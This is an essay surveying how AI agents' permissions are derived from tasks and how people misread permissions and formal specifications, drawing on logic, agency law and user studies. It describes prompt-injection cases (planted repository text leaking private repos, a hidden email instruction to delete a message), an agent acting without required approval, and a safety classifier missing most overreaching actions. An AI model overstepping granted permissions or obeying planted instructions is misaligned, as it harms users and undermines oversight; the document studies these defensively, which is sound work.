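3. You may burn the letter. (From 2, by free choice.)

Any act at all could replace burning. Permission to delete one test file would yield permission to wipe the drive.

One solution is to keep the rule behind step 2 and deny that free choice is a matter of logic. On this account, a listener infers the choice from the speaker's decision to say "or", and the speaker can cancel that inference by adding "but I forget which". An agent may therefore choose if the manager herself writes "archive or delete", but not if a program derives "archive or delete" from her permission to archive, because then nobody has offered a choice.

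Another way out is to reject step 2. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished weak permission, which is only the absence of a prohibition, from strong permission, which some authority has granted. A grant to post needn't extend to "post or burn", because nobody granted that. But somebody still has to say which consequences a grant covers. If it covered none, the manager would have to name each of the 412 files, which would make the grant useless.

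A third approach redefines permission so that an act is permissible only if every way of doing it is acceptable. Free choice is then valid and step 2 fails, because burning the letter is an unacceptable way of posting or burning it. But permission for a general act now extends to every particular way of doing it. Posting the letter with a stolen stamp is a way of posting it, so permission to post the letter would include permission to use a stolen stamp. To avoid this, the definition has to cover only normal or relevant ways, and logic doesn't determine which ways those are. This is O'Neill's problem about finer details. The inference from general to particular is also the one that matters most for an agent, because it has to apply a general rule to particular files.

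David Lewis raised a related problem in 1979. A servant is under orders to carry rocks every day, and his master then tells him he may take Friday off. The problem is to say which ways of spending Friday the master has permitted. Presumably they don't include setting fire to the house. Lewis considered several rules for how far a new permission extends and was satisfied with none of them.

The rule behind step 2 also proves less about means than it appears to. Suppose it would be acceptable for the agent to obtain the delete right, remove the files and give the right back. Obtaining the right is then permissible in the technical sense, but it doesn't follow that the agent may obtain the right and keep it. The rule can give the wrong result for preconditions too. Nobody can restore a deleted certificate unless someone has deleted it, so permission to restore the deleted certificates would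 imply permission for someone to have deleted them.

### The reply from agency law

A lawyer might find all this beside the point, because agency law, which governs how people act on others' behalf, doesn't treat authority as a matter of entailment. People have instructed others to act for them for centuries without listing every step. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has authority to do what the principal has designated or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. An employee told to drive a van to another city may buy fuel, but may not sell the spare wheel to pay for it.

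When the manager approves a task, the agent has authority to do A if a reasonable person in its position would conclude that she wants A done as part of the task, unless the agent learns something that changes that conclusion. This is a better premise than the transfer premise because it can cover steps that aren't strictly necessary, and it excludes necessary steps that she would obviously refuse, such as using a colleague's password.

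This is easily confused with a much looser argument, that the manager would have said yes if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* distinguishes between presuming that a person has consented and presuming that they would have. Doctors rely on the second kind of "presumed consent" when a patient is unconscious and nobody can ask, but that reason doesn't apply here because the manager is at her desk and can be asked.

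Under the legal standard, an agent that knows what the principal means must follow that meaning. Otherwise it must read the instruction as a reasonable person would, in light of the circumstances it has notice of and its duty of loyalty, so it can't pick a reading just because it lets the agent finish the task. The test applies at the time the agent acts, so an approval from Monday may not cover files that the sales team uploads on Thursday. A reasonable agent also asks the principal about an unclear instruction when asking is easy.

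When a human agent interprets a mandate, a court can decide afterwards whether the interpretation was reasonable, and the agent may have to pay damages if it wasn't. *Clarifying Mutual Consent's Role in Agency Law* separates the authority an agent receives from the duties the agent owes, and argues that a principal can confer authority by a unilateral act. A click could therefore be enough to confer authority, but a program isn't a legal person and can't owe the manager loyalty or compensation. If the same model interprets the mandate and judges whether its interpretation is reasonable, the standard does little to constrain it. A check from outside the model has to replace the court and the threat of damages.

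Refusals need less interpretation than permissions. *Contentment is not consent* points out that an objection has moral and legal force even when the person objecting could not have given valid consent. By analogy, an agent can reasonably accept a restriction on weaker evidence than it would need for a permission. If the manager once wrote "careful with the sales folder", the agent has a good reason to stop at that folder, but an equally casual remark that seemed to allow deletion would be a poor reason to delete anything.

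### The positions applied to the drive

The accounts agree about most of the files: the agent may delete a leftover that the rule matches, but it may not use its wide right on an unrelated file. The table shows some less obvious cases, assuming the manager saw only the rule.

| Act | If private intention fixes scope | If evidence fixes scope, as Dougherty argues | Under agency law |
|---|---|---|---|
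| Delete a testimonial that the rule matches | Probably outside | Outside, because the name is evidence against it | No authority, because the agent can see the name |
| Delete a test certificate that the rule matches | Probably outside | Depends on what a proper check would find | Depends on what a reasonable agent would notice |
| Delete a leftover named "old_test" that the rule misses | Probably inside | Unclear | Unclear, so the agent should ask |
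| Erase files permanently when a recycle bin is available | Outside, if she had the bin in mind | Probably outside | Probably no authority |

The entry in the intention column is "probably" because the manager has two conflicting intentions. She intends the agent to delete whatever the rule matches, but also to delete only leftovers. An account based on intention needs a way to decide which one counts, and O'Neill's point about descriptions applies to intentions as much as to consent.

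The "old_test" files are difficult for a different reason. Dougherty counts a request as a way of consenting, and the manager's original request to delete the old test files covers them. She then approved a narrower rule, but the model wrote that rule, and she may not have meant to withdraw any of her earlier consent. The evidence supports both readings, and keeping a file by mistake does almost no harm, so the agent should leave the eight files alone until it has asked her.

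A fuller screen would change some of these answers. If she had approved a list of all 412 names, there would be much stronger evidence that she meant to include the testimonials, even if she privately assumed they weren't there, as in the Labrador example. But if the agent has good reason to think she didn't read to the end of the list, on Dougherty's account that is evidence against including them.

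The testimonials also may not be the office manager's to delete. Manson describes a co-owner who lets a friend use an item without knowing that the other owner has already sold it. The co-owner's consent is clear but has no effect. He also sets aside institutional permissions, such as building consent, where an official must apply criteria rather than decide at will. The office manager is closer to that official than to a patient offering an arm. If the sales team owns the testimonials, the agent might lack permission to delete them even if she read and understood all 412 names and sincerely approved the deletion.

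## Experiments on whether people can check a formal specification

An approver who sees the full text of a rule still has to work out what it allows, and researchers have tested how well people do this with formal specifications. Engineers often expect people to do well, and call formulas "interpretable", because every symbol has a fixed meaning that can be put into English. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of languages for stating what must happen and when. They found 25 from 2012 to 2022, none of which had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

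### Judging plans in a game

Siu and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested 62 adults, 13 of whom said they knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Each participant judged 30 cases from a simple grid game in which a blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Each map came with a specification in signal temporal logic (STL) that limited which plans blue could follow, shown as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants chose among three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan that meets it loses.

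Here is an invented formula in the same logic:

F₀₋₁₂ flag ∧ F₁₃₋₃₀ home ∧ G₀₋₁₂ (distance to red ≥ 2)

F stands for "finally" and means something happens at least once in the interval. G stands for "globally" and means something holds throughout the interval. So blue must reach the flag at some step from 0 to 12, be home at some step from 13 to 30, and stay at least two squares away from red throughout steps 0 to 12. Suppose red catches blue whenever they are less than two squares apart.

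The specification is unsafe because its third condition stops at step 12, which allows blue to walk home right past the red player and lose. A reader may instead picture a sensible plan in which blue goes around the red player, picks up the flag and returns the same way. That plan meets the specification and wins, so a reader who checks only that plan will wrongly judge the specification safe.

Participants answered 45 percent of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33 percent. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given about 50 percent.

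Participants tended to judge specifications valid even when they weren't. They were right more often than wrong on valid specifications (d = 0.82, where d is a difference measured in standard deviations), but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose (d = −1.12). Both effects are large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, as in the example above. For an approver, this error is worse than rejecting a valid specification, because it means approving a dangerous one.

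Participants tended to prefer the English version, but neither English nor the decision tree significantly changed their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right (d = 0.09). People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident whether or not their answers were correct. Asking approvers whether they are sure would therefore probably reveal little about whether they are right.

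### Making people try out plans

One possible remedy is to make people work through some plans before they answer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, with 55 participants and a similar game in which Blue had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications, this time choosing only between valid and invalid.

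| Condition | What participants had to do before answering | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Active learning | Draw three winning routes to answer "valid", or one losing route to answer "invalid" | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Active learning with feedback | The same, but software rejected routes that broke the specification | 67% | 40 minutes |

The extra work roughly doubled the time but didn't significantly change accuracy. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 45 percent in the first study, but guessing between two answers would give 50 percent. Hurley and colleagues also left out eight people who had given up on the task, which probably raised the averages.

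The drawings suggest why the exercise didn't help. In the group without feedback, 34 percent of the routes broke the specification. When the specification was unsafe, participants who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn routes that met it than those who correctly called it invalid. An unsafe specification can allow many winning routes, so drawing three of them doesn't show that it is valid. To show that it was invalid, participants needed only one losing route that it allowed. Some who correctly answered "invalid" seem to have done so because they drew a losing route that the specification in fact ruled out.

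One participant's better method was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find and display them. The office manager could similarly ask which file she would most hate to lose and whether its name begins with "test".

The bias towards answering "valid" did not reappear in this study. A specification's validity did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. The specifications were longer than in the first study, there was no third answer, and two of the groups had to do more work to answer "valid" than "invalid". Any of these differences might have hidden the bias, or the bias may be weaker than the first study suggests.

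### Misreading "until" and "if"

A talk on robot planning prompted the next set of experiments. The speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats time as a sequence of states, and an audience with some knowledge of the logic didn't notice. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues then spent two years collecting the mistakes people make with LTL, which they report in *Little Tricky Logic*. They tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Many of the questions concerned a panel of red, green and blue lights.

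One formula was "Red until Blue". It means that the blue light comes on at some point and the red light stays on until then.

| What the lights do | Does it satisfy "Red until Blue"? |
|---|---|
| Red is on for two steps, then Red goes off and Blue comes on | Yes |
| Red is on for two steps, then both are on | Yes |
| Red stays on forever and Blue never comes on | No |

About half the students in one round, and nine of 11 in another, seemed to think that Blue never has to come on. Others thought that Red has to go off when Blue comes on. The second mistake could easily mislead someone approving permissions. Read as an LTL formula, "the agent has write access until the manager confirms" is satisfied even if the agent keeps its access after she confirms, though most English speakers would expect the access to end.

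Another formula was "Red => after(after(after(Red)))", where "=>" means "if … then" and "after" means "in the next state". It requires only that if the red light is on in the first state, it is on again three states later. Several people thought it meant that whenever the red light is on, it is on again three states later. The formula would need "always" in front to mean that. Four of the researchers made this mistake, although each of them translated only three formulas. Someone who made the same mistake when approving a safety rule would think the rule applied throughout the job when it covered only the first moment.

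People made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. In the two later student rounds and the researchers' round, 15 to 24 percent of translations from LTL into English were wrong, compared with 28 to 47 percent from English into LTL. The error rate for reading may understate how often people misunderstand a formula, which matters if a model writes the formula and a person only reads it. A reader can translate "Red until Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" and get full marks while misunderstanding "until". Greenman and colleagues added questions about particular sequences of lights partly to catch this.

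Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers to those questions and found that people were generally better at recognising sequences that satisfied a formula than sequences that violated it. This is some evidence of the bias towards "valid" in a different task and with better-trained readers.

### Why other studies look more favourable

Some earlier experiments used Z, a specification notation built on set theory and logic. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, tested 120 people who knew it. In their experiment on "if … then" statements, people drew the right conclusion 79 percent of the time when the material was abstract and 90 percent of the time when it described realistic systems. (Realistic material didn't always help. On many tasks in their other experiments, the abstract group did better.)

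In one item about a nuclear reactor, participants read that if the cooler temperature is above the maximum, the status is not "OK". They also read that the status is not "OK", and had to say what follows about the temperature. Nothing follows, because something else may have gone wrong. On items of this form, up to 45 percent of participants drew a conclusion anyway. Vinter and colleagues point out that a team review may miss a mistake that its members share. A second approver might therefore add less protection than hoped.

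*Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) tested 25 students near the end of a course on Z. The students correctly answered 89 percent of questions about symbols and 79 percent of those about implications, but only 66 percent when one implication was nested inside another. Their lowest score, 63 percent, was on operations whose conditions did not cover every situation.

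In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues at the University of Freiburg studied a language that looks like ordinary English. They analysed answers from 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers. For each of 17 sentence patterns, participants decided whether each of four timelines satisfied the sentence. People with no training in the language got 75 percent right, and those with some training got 79 percent. Answers were 99 percent correct for the simplest pattern, "it is always the case that R holds".

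Participants often misread other sentences that look just as plain. "If R holds, then S holds as well" allows S to hold without R, but 36 percent of participants thought S couldn't hold without R. The office manager could make the same mistake and read "if I approve a file, the agent deletes it" as a promise that the agent won't delete anything else. On questions about whether "once R becomes satisfied" covers a case where R is true from the start, no more than 17 percent gave the official answer.

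The language itself caused some of the errors. Its designers accidentally gave "holds after at most" two meanings, so in one pattern it means that something holds permanently and in another that it holds only for a while. Participants scored 53 percent on the first pattern and about 90 percent on the second. Henkel and colleagues also deliberately chose many awkward phrases, so they expect better results on the sentences engineers use most, though they warn that real requirements can be more complicated.

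| Study | Readers | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Mostly untrained | Decide whether every permitted plan wins | 45% |
| Hurley and colleagues | Mostly untrained | The same, with two answers instead of three | 65% |
| Vinter and colleagues | Z users | Draw a conclusion from an "if … then" statement | 79–90% |
| Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer | Students on a Z course | Recognise symbols; interpret incomplete operations | 89%; 63% |
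| Henkel and colleagues | Mostly engineers and computer scientists | Decide whether one timeline satisfies one sentence | 75–79% |

Training explains part of the disagreement. In the Freiburg study, experience with formal logic correlated strongly with the number of right answers (r = 0.65), while experience in requirements engineering did not correlate significantly. Vinter and colleagues also found that experienced Z users did better.

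The task seems to matter at least as much. Participants in Freiburg compared a sentence with a timeline they were given. In the Lincoln Laboratory games, participants had to think of the plans themselves, and one bad plan among all those allowed made the specification unsafe. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's results also suggest that the task matters. The same students' results fell from 89 percent to 63 percent when the question moved from symbols to what an operation failed to cover. An approver's job is closer to the harder tasks, since the office manager has to think of the testimonials herself.

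### Real approvers and machine-written specifications

The 45 percent figure does not apply directly to people approving AI agents. The participants were new to the game, whereas the manager knows her own drive. They also had little to lose. Siu and colleagues paid them $5 for taking part, 67 cents for each correct answer and a $25 bonus for the best score. Someone whose own files are at risk may check more carefully. On the other hand, the games gave participants a clear goal in advance, and the specifications were much simpler than most robots would need. Half of the specifications in the first study were invalid, and nobody knows how the bias changes when invalid ones are rare.

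Participants in these studies also had no AI system to explain the specification. This omission is important now because models both write and explain specifications. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), validated specifications written by models covered 36.0 percent of a benchmark, compared with 30.5 percent for those written by people.

In some recent studies, people rated such specifications, which is easier than finding their faults. The 17 trained students in *SpecSyn* (2026) rated machine-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed structured-English specifications that models had written from food-safety law. They rated these highly for completeness, although their comments revealed missing clauses and invented details.

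Careful reviewers can catch errors that a proof misses. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a human review of 300 formalised programming problems that found errors in 21 of them. The test set had 14 known errors in the specifications, and review alone caught nine. In all nine cases, a computer had already proved that a runnable check agreed with the specification. The proof was correct, but the specification and the check contained the same error. We don't know how many errors the reviewers missed.

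*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a test with an AI explainer. Its tool translates a program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules so that the translation doesn't obscure details. A language model then compares the English with the user's request, highlights suspicious lines and asks the user about them, such as a line that discards records the user expected to keep.

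Two experienced programmers judged that 325 of 394 bugs were visible in the English version. They already had the failing tests and error messages, though, so this doesn't show that a reader without them would notice the bugs. In larger trials with simulated users, the share of correct programs rose from 29–73 percent to 65–94 percent, depending on the model and the benchmark. Much of the benefit seems to come from directing attention. When Yuan and colleagues removed the links between the request and the English text, the success rate in one test fell from 92 to 72 percent. But the simulated users could consult a correct solution, so the trials didn't test users who were unsure what they wanted.

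Only eight people, four of them programmers, took part in the main user study. They rated the tool highest of the four they tried for finding problems and understanding the code, and it balanced time and correctness well on the longer tasks. However, every task started with faulty code, so a participant who assumed that something was wrong was always right. The study therefore can't show whether people would approve an unsafe program when the AI had highlighted nothing.

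## How permissions are derived from a task and how people misread them

Since the 1970s, security engineers have had a standard rule, called least privilege, that a program or person should hold only the rights the job requires. An agent limited in this way can do less damage if it makes a mistake or follows a hostile instruction.

Most software has far more permissions than it needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, which found that 99.8 percent had excess permissions. Their main example is a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one code repository. This takes two read-only tools, but one common type of access token gives the assistant about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access.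 They describe a reported attack on such a setup, in which text planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could only read one repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix some code, which requires write permission.

The minimum permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, compare two ways of preparing a report. The agent could process approved records locally, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan but not for the task. They propose that an agent first look for an adequate plan π whose required permissions A(π) are all among the permissions G it already has (A(π) ⊆ G), and ask for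 more only if it finds no such plan.

### From the user's words to a rule

The 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed get their internal rules in four main ways.

| Source of the internal rules | Systems | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A model predicts them | 7 | A request, its context or earlier choices |
| A model compiles them | 4 | A policy in everyday language |
| A fixed procedure translates them | 2 | Labels or menu choices |
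| They are identical to the user's policy | 9 | Mostly labels, menu choices, structured rules or code |

(One system appears in three rows, and another has no internal rules at all.)

If a model predicts the rules, the office manager types only "delete the old test files", and the model infers that the agent needs to list and delete files. If a model compiles them, she might write "never touch the sales folder", and the model turns that into a formal rule. Either model can get her meaning wrong. If the system enforces a rule exactly as she wrote it, nothing can mistranslate it, but she has to write it correctly. In the experiments on temporal logic, people made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them.

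Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a setting, off by default, that let a model review actions in the user's place.

The Claude chatbot was harder to predict. It created an email draft without asking, even though the setting for drafts was "Needs approval", and the browser's log marked the action as needing no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but they reproduced the behaviour at least three times. Someone who chose that setting would reasonably have expected Claude to ask first.

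### Searching for the smallest set

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the two systems with a fixed translation procedure. The system works with OAuth, the protocol behind the screens where you choose whether to let an app access your Google account. OAuth divides access into scopes, each of which allows a set of operations.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a free afternoon and book a meeting. The agent submits a plan with two operations: list events and create an event. In this invented example, the calendar service offers three scopes:

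| Scope | Operations it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | List events, read an event, read the guest list | 3 |
| Editor | List, create, change and delete events | 4 |
| Full access | All 12 operations | 12 |

The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Let *r*, *e* and *f* equal 1 if the system selects the reader, editor or full-access scope, and 0 otherwise. The system then solves this problem:

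minimise 3*r* + 4*e* + 12*f*

subject to *r* + *e* + *f* ≥ 1 (some scope must allow listing)

and *e* + *f* ≥ 1 (some scope must allow creating).

A simpler method would choose the narrowest scope for each operation separately, giving reader for listing and editor for creating, with a total weight of 7. The editor scope alone covers both operations with a weight of 4, so the system selects it. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have authorising scopes in more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

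MiniScope then asks the user to approve the editor scope once, for the session, or permanently. If the user agrees, a checker outside the model compares each later operation with the granted scopes and blocks anything outside them.

The derived permissions are the smallest set the service offers that covers the task, which can still be more than the task needs. For example, the editor scope lets the agent delete events, though the plan doesn't include deleting any.

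Counting operations is also a crude measure of danger. A scope with three operations, one of which erases the calendar, would score lower than a scope with four that only read. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another cost model, but someone then has to decide how many reads are as bad as one deletion. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique.

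Where the cost model is acceptable, the search clearly works better than asking a language model to choose. On synthetic requests for ten real applications, commercial models reached only 70 to 83 percent optimality and open models 20 to 34 percent, though newer models would probably do better. Zhu and colleagues also ran the search on connectors already in use and found six with more access than they needed.

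### Predicting what a task needs

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, predicts permissions from the task description alone. The data are 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. Each description is labelled with the permissions the task requires, from a list of 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100. Each permission has a risk weight from 1 to 3, so an agent that holds all 15 has a risk score of 31.

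Restricting agents to the permissions of their department removed 27.9 percent of this score. The task predictor removed 84.2 percent alone and 84.4 percent when combined with the departmental limits. The additional 0.2 points were not an improvement, because they came from two tasks where the departmental limits took away a permission the task needed.

Removing any permission raises the score on this measure, so an agent with no permissions would score 100 percent. It is therefore just as important to check whether legitimate tasks keep the permissions they need. With both restrictions in place, 23 percent of the tasks lacked at least one. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both. Claude Haiku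 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left only 11 percent of tasks short of a permission at its main setting but granted more unnecessary access.

One permission, reading the database, accounted for a quarter of the predictor's excess grants. Noyan argues that a better predictor would not solve this, because the same permission covers both harmless and sensitive data. Similarly, the right to delete anything on the office manager's drive covers both harmless and harmful deletions.

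Another approach is to learn from what people have allowed before. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to "train" an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with which tools. Their model predicted these decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was 66.9 percent when it had no record of a person's earlier choices, and a record of choices from one to four requests raised accuracy by 10.8 percent.

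But the choices themselves were often poor by the researchers' standard, which was whether the tool needed the data. Ninety-seven percent of participants shared something unnecessary at least once. When people wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. Even when they correctly saw that it was unnecessary, they shared it in nearly 38 percent of cases. Some may not have minded, since the data was imaginary and much of it was not sensitive. Still, a model that predicted these choices perfectly would reproduce the oversharing, and its accuracy score would not show this.

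Ambiguous requests are even harder. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reads the session record and blocks actions it flags as dangerous. They wrote 128 requests about maintaining software systems that made the user's goal clear but left open which things to act on, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. "Delete the old test files" would be an example of such a request.

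The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. Part of the reason was that edits to files inside the project, 36.8 percent of all the actions, skipped the classifier, and agents often edited a file when the expected command was unavailable. On clean-up tasks the miss rate reached 92.9 percent. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3 percent of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the legitimate ones.

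Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17 percent on real usage. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts their 81 percent, because they chose ambiguous requests and most real requests are not ambiguous. Their figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, but better evidence of what happens when the user's words don't settle the scope. The test also dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans.

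### When the model writes its own mandate

MiniScope searches for the smallest set of permissions that a plan needs, and the agent writes the plan. If the plan includes deleting a message, that set includes the right to delete. Michael and Roesner are right to class the translation as deterministic. The circularity objection is that its input comes from the model that the permissions should restrain. The transfer argument from task to permission already needed a premise about what the task requires, and here the agent supplies that premise.

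Zhu and colleagues answer that the user's review resolves this circularity. In their example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about a film night. The email contains a hidden instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which now needs full access to Gmail, so MiniScope shows the user a new permission request. The user can see that replying to an invitation shouldn't require that access and can refuse.

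This works only when the bad step needs a new scope. A user who chose "always allow" for full access last month would see no permission request. Zhu and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within a scope, so an agent allowed to send email could still send it to the wrong person.

Another answer is to fix the permissions before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), permissions are predicted before any repository text or tool output is available. Once software outside the model has validated the prediction, it becomes a ceiling for the whole task. The agent can later propose permissions for its helpers, but only below that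 ceiling. Noyan's predictor is also separate from the agent and sees only the task description. Noyan concedes that if an attacker has altered the description, the predictor will grant too much.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that authorises the operations a task implies and asks the user about any departure from them. Zhou and Zhang make a similar distinction. If the user has allowed the agent to send a report to "our partner contact", the agent may use a trusted directory to establish that this is Alice. If a document contains a request to copy in Bob, granting it would extend the user's permission, and only someone with the authority to extend that permission can agree.

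These measures deal better with hostile text than with misunderstanding. A system could derive permissions perfectly from the office manager's rule and still let the agent delete the testimonials and certificates. A second model might well misread her request in the same way. Finalizing the permissions before any model has seen the drive can make this worse, because they can't account for the testimonials.

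Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages. The agent would first get enough access to see what is there, then ask for whatever else its plan requires. This seems the best of the proposals for the office manager, since listing file names does little harm and would reveal the certificates before anyone grants permission to delete. But in the second stage, she has to understand the agent's permission request.

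### The rule for Jana

Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, found that people could set the rule "Allow Jana to read and write this file" and be wrong about what it did, even though it looks much easier to understand than a formula in temporal logic. They asked 54 science, engineering and mathematics students, none of whom had worked as a system administrator, to act as a teaching assistant managing a music department's file server.

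In one task, a colleague called Jana complains that she can't edit a handout on four-part harmony, and the participant has to give her access. Jana belongs to two groups, and one group's rule allows access to the handout while the other's denies it. On Windows the deny rule overrides the allow rule, so Jana has no access.

Many participants added a rule that named Jana and allowed her to read and write the file. The Windows permissions screen then showed her as allowed, but the group's denial overrode the new rule and she remained locked out. Windows could display her effective permission after three mouse clicks, but many participants assumed they had finished.

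Even a participant who found the problem had no good way to fix it. Removing the group's denial might open the handout to its other members, and removing Jana from the group might change her access to other files.

Reeder and colleagues designed a different conflict rule, in which a rule about one person overrides a rule about a group. They also built a grid that showed the effective permission for each person and file as a coloured square. Each participant used one of three combinations.

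| Task | Grid, specific rule wins | Grid, Windows rule | Windows screen, Windows rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jana: give her access despite a group's denial | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo: same structure as Jana | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| Charles: add him to a group but keep his access | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Lance: keep him out of a folder | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Kent: the reverse of Charles | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Adria: the reverse of Lance | 61% | 83% | 39% |
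| All six tasks | 70% | 42% | 33% |

The first two columns use the same grid, so the conflict rule explains the difference between them. For Jana, changing the rule raised accuracy from 11 to 89 percent. When a participant clicked Jana's red square to allow access, it could stay red under the Windows rule, but it turned green under the other rule.

*More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), the published version of the study, concludes that small changes in how a system combines rules can affect usability in ways that no interface can correct. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. Showing the effective permission in a grid raised overall accuracy by only 8 points, and on the Jana task people did worse with the grid than with the ordinary Windows screen. But this was only one design, and a screen that named the group responsible for the denial might have done better,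 as might Salmon, an earlier interface built to show effective permissions.

The new rule is also not always safer. In the Kent task, the goal is for a group's denial to override permissions that Kent already has, and half of those using the new rule got it wrong. That mistake leaves someone with access they shouldn't have, whereas a mistake in the Jana task only leaves Jana without access she needs. Reeder and colleagues accept this risk because the grid makes such exceptions easier to spot. They had no data on how often each type of task comes up in real offices.

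The Lance task shows the more dangerous kind of misreading on Windows. One rule denies Lance access to an administrative folder, but another lets one of his groups read the gradebook inside it. Windows gives priority to the rule about the more specific file, so Lance can open the gradebook. Anyone who read only the rule naming him would conclude that he couldn't. None of the 18 participants using the ordinary Windows screen completed this task correctly.

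These participants were writing rules. An approver usually only has to read them, which is easier in one respect, but an approver who sees only the new rule is even less likely to notice the group.

### Names that suggest too little

Permission names can mislead even without any conflict. The GitHub scope that gave Parkinson and colleagues' assistant its 40 tools is called "repo", which sounds as if it covers one repository. In Google Calendar, Zhu and colleagues found that "events.readonly" allows fewer operations than "events.owned.readonly", although the first name sounds broader. A scope can allow more kinds of operation on fewer events, so it isn't obvious which one a cautious person should prefer. Allow-rules for shell commands in Claude Code can also match more commands than a reader expects.

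An approver can also read an accurate screen correctly and still be wrong about what the agent can do. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that lets the agent send mail without those limits. The mail service would accept the credential and deliver the summary to Bob. Michael and Roesner found a related problem with how long a permission lasted in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Its warning stated that permission to delete files in a folder would end when the user began a new task, but the old session kept the permission and could use it again if the user reopened that session.

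Studies of phones suggest that many people don't read permissions at all. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3 percent of the online respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

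Accepting the list also didn't mean that people approved of how apps then used their permissions. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) recorded permission use on 36 people's phones and then asked them about particular occasions. At least 80 percent of participants would have blocked at least one of these uses, and participants overall wanted to block over a third of them.

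Robinson and Bonneau studied the permissions that websites request when people log in with Facebook in *Cognitive Disconnect* (2014). Users generally understood what a site could read from their profiles but not how much it could post. They expected different behaviour from different sites, although Facebook enforced the same permission for all of them.

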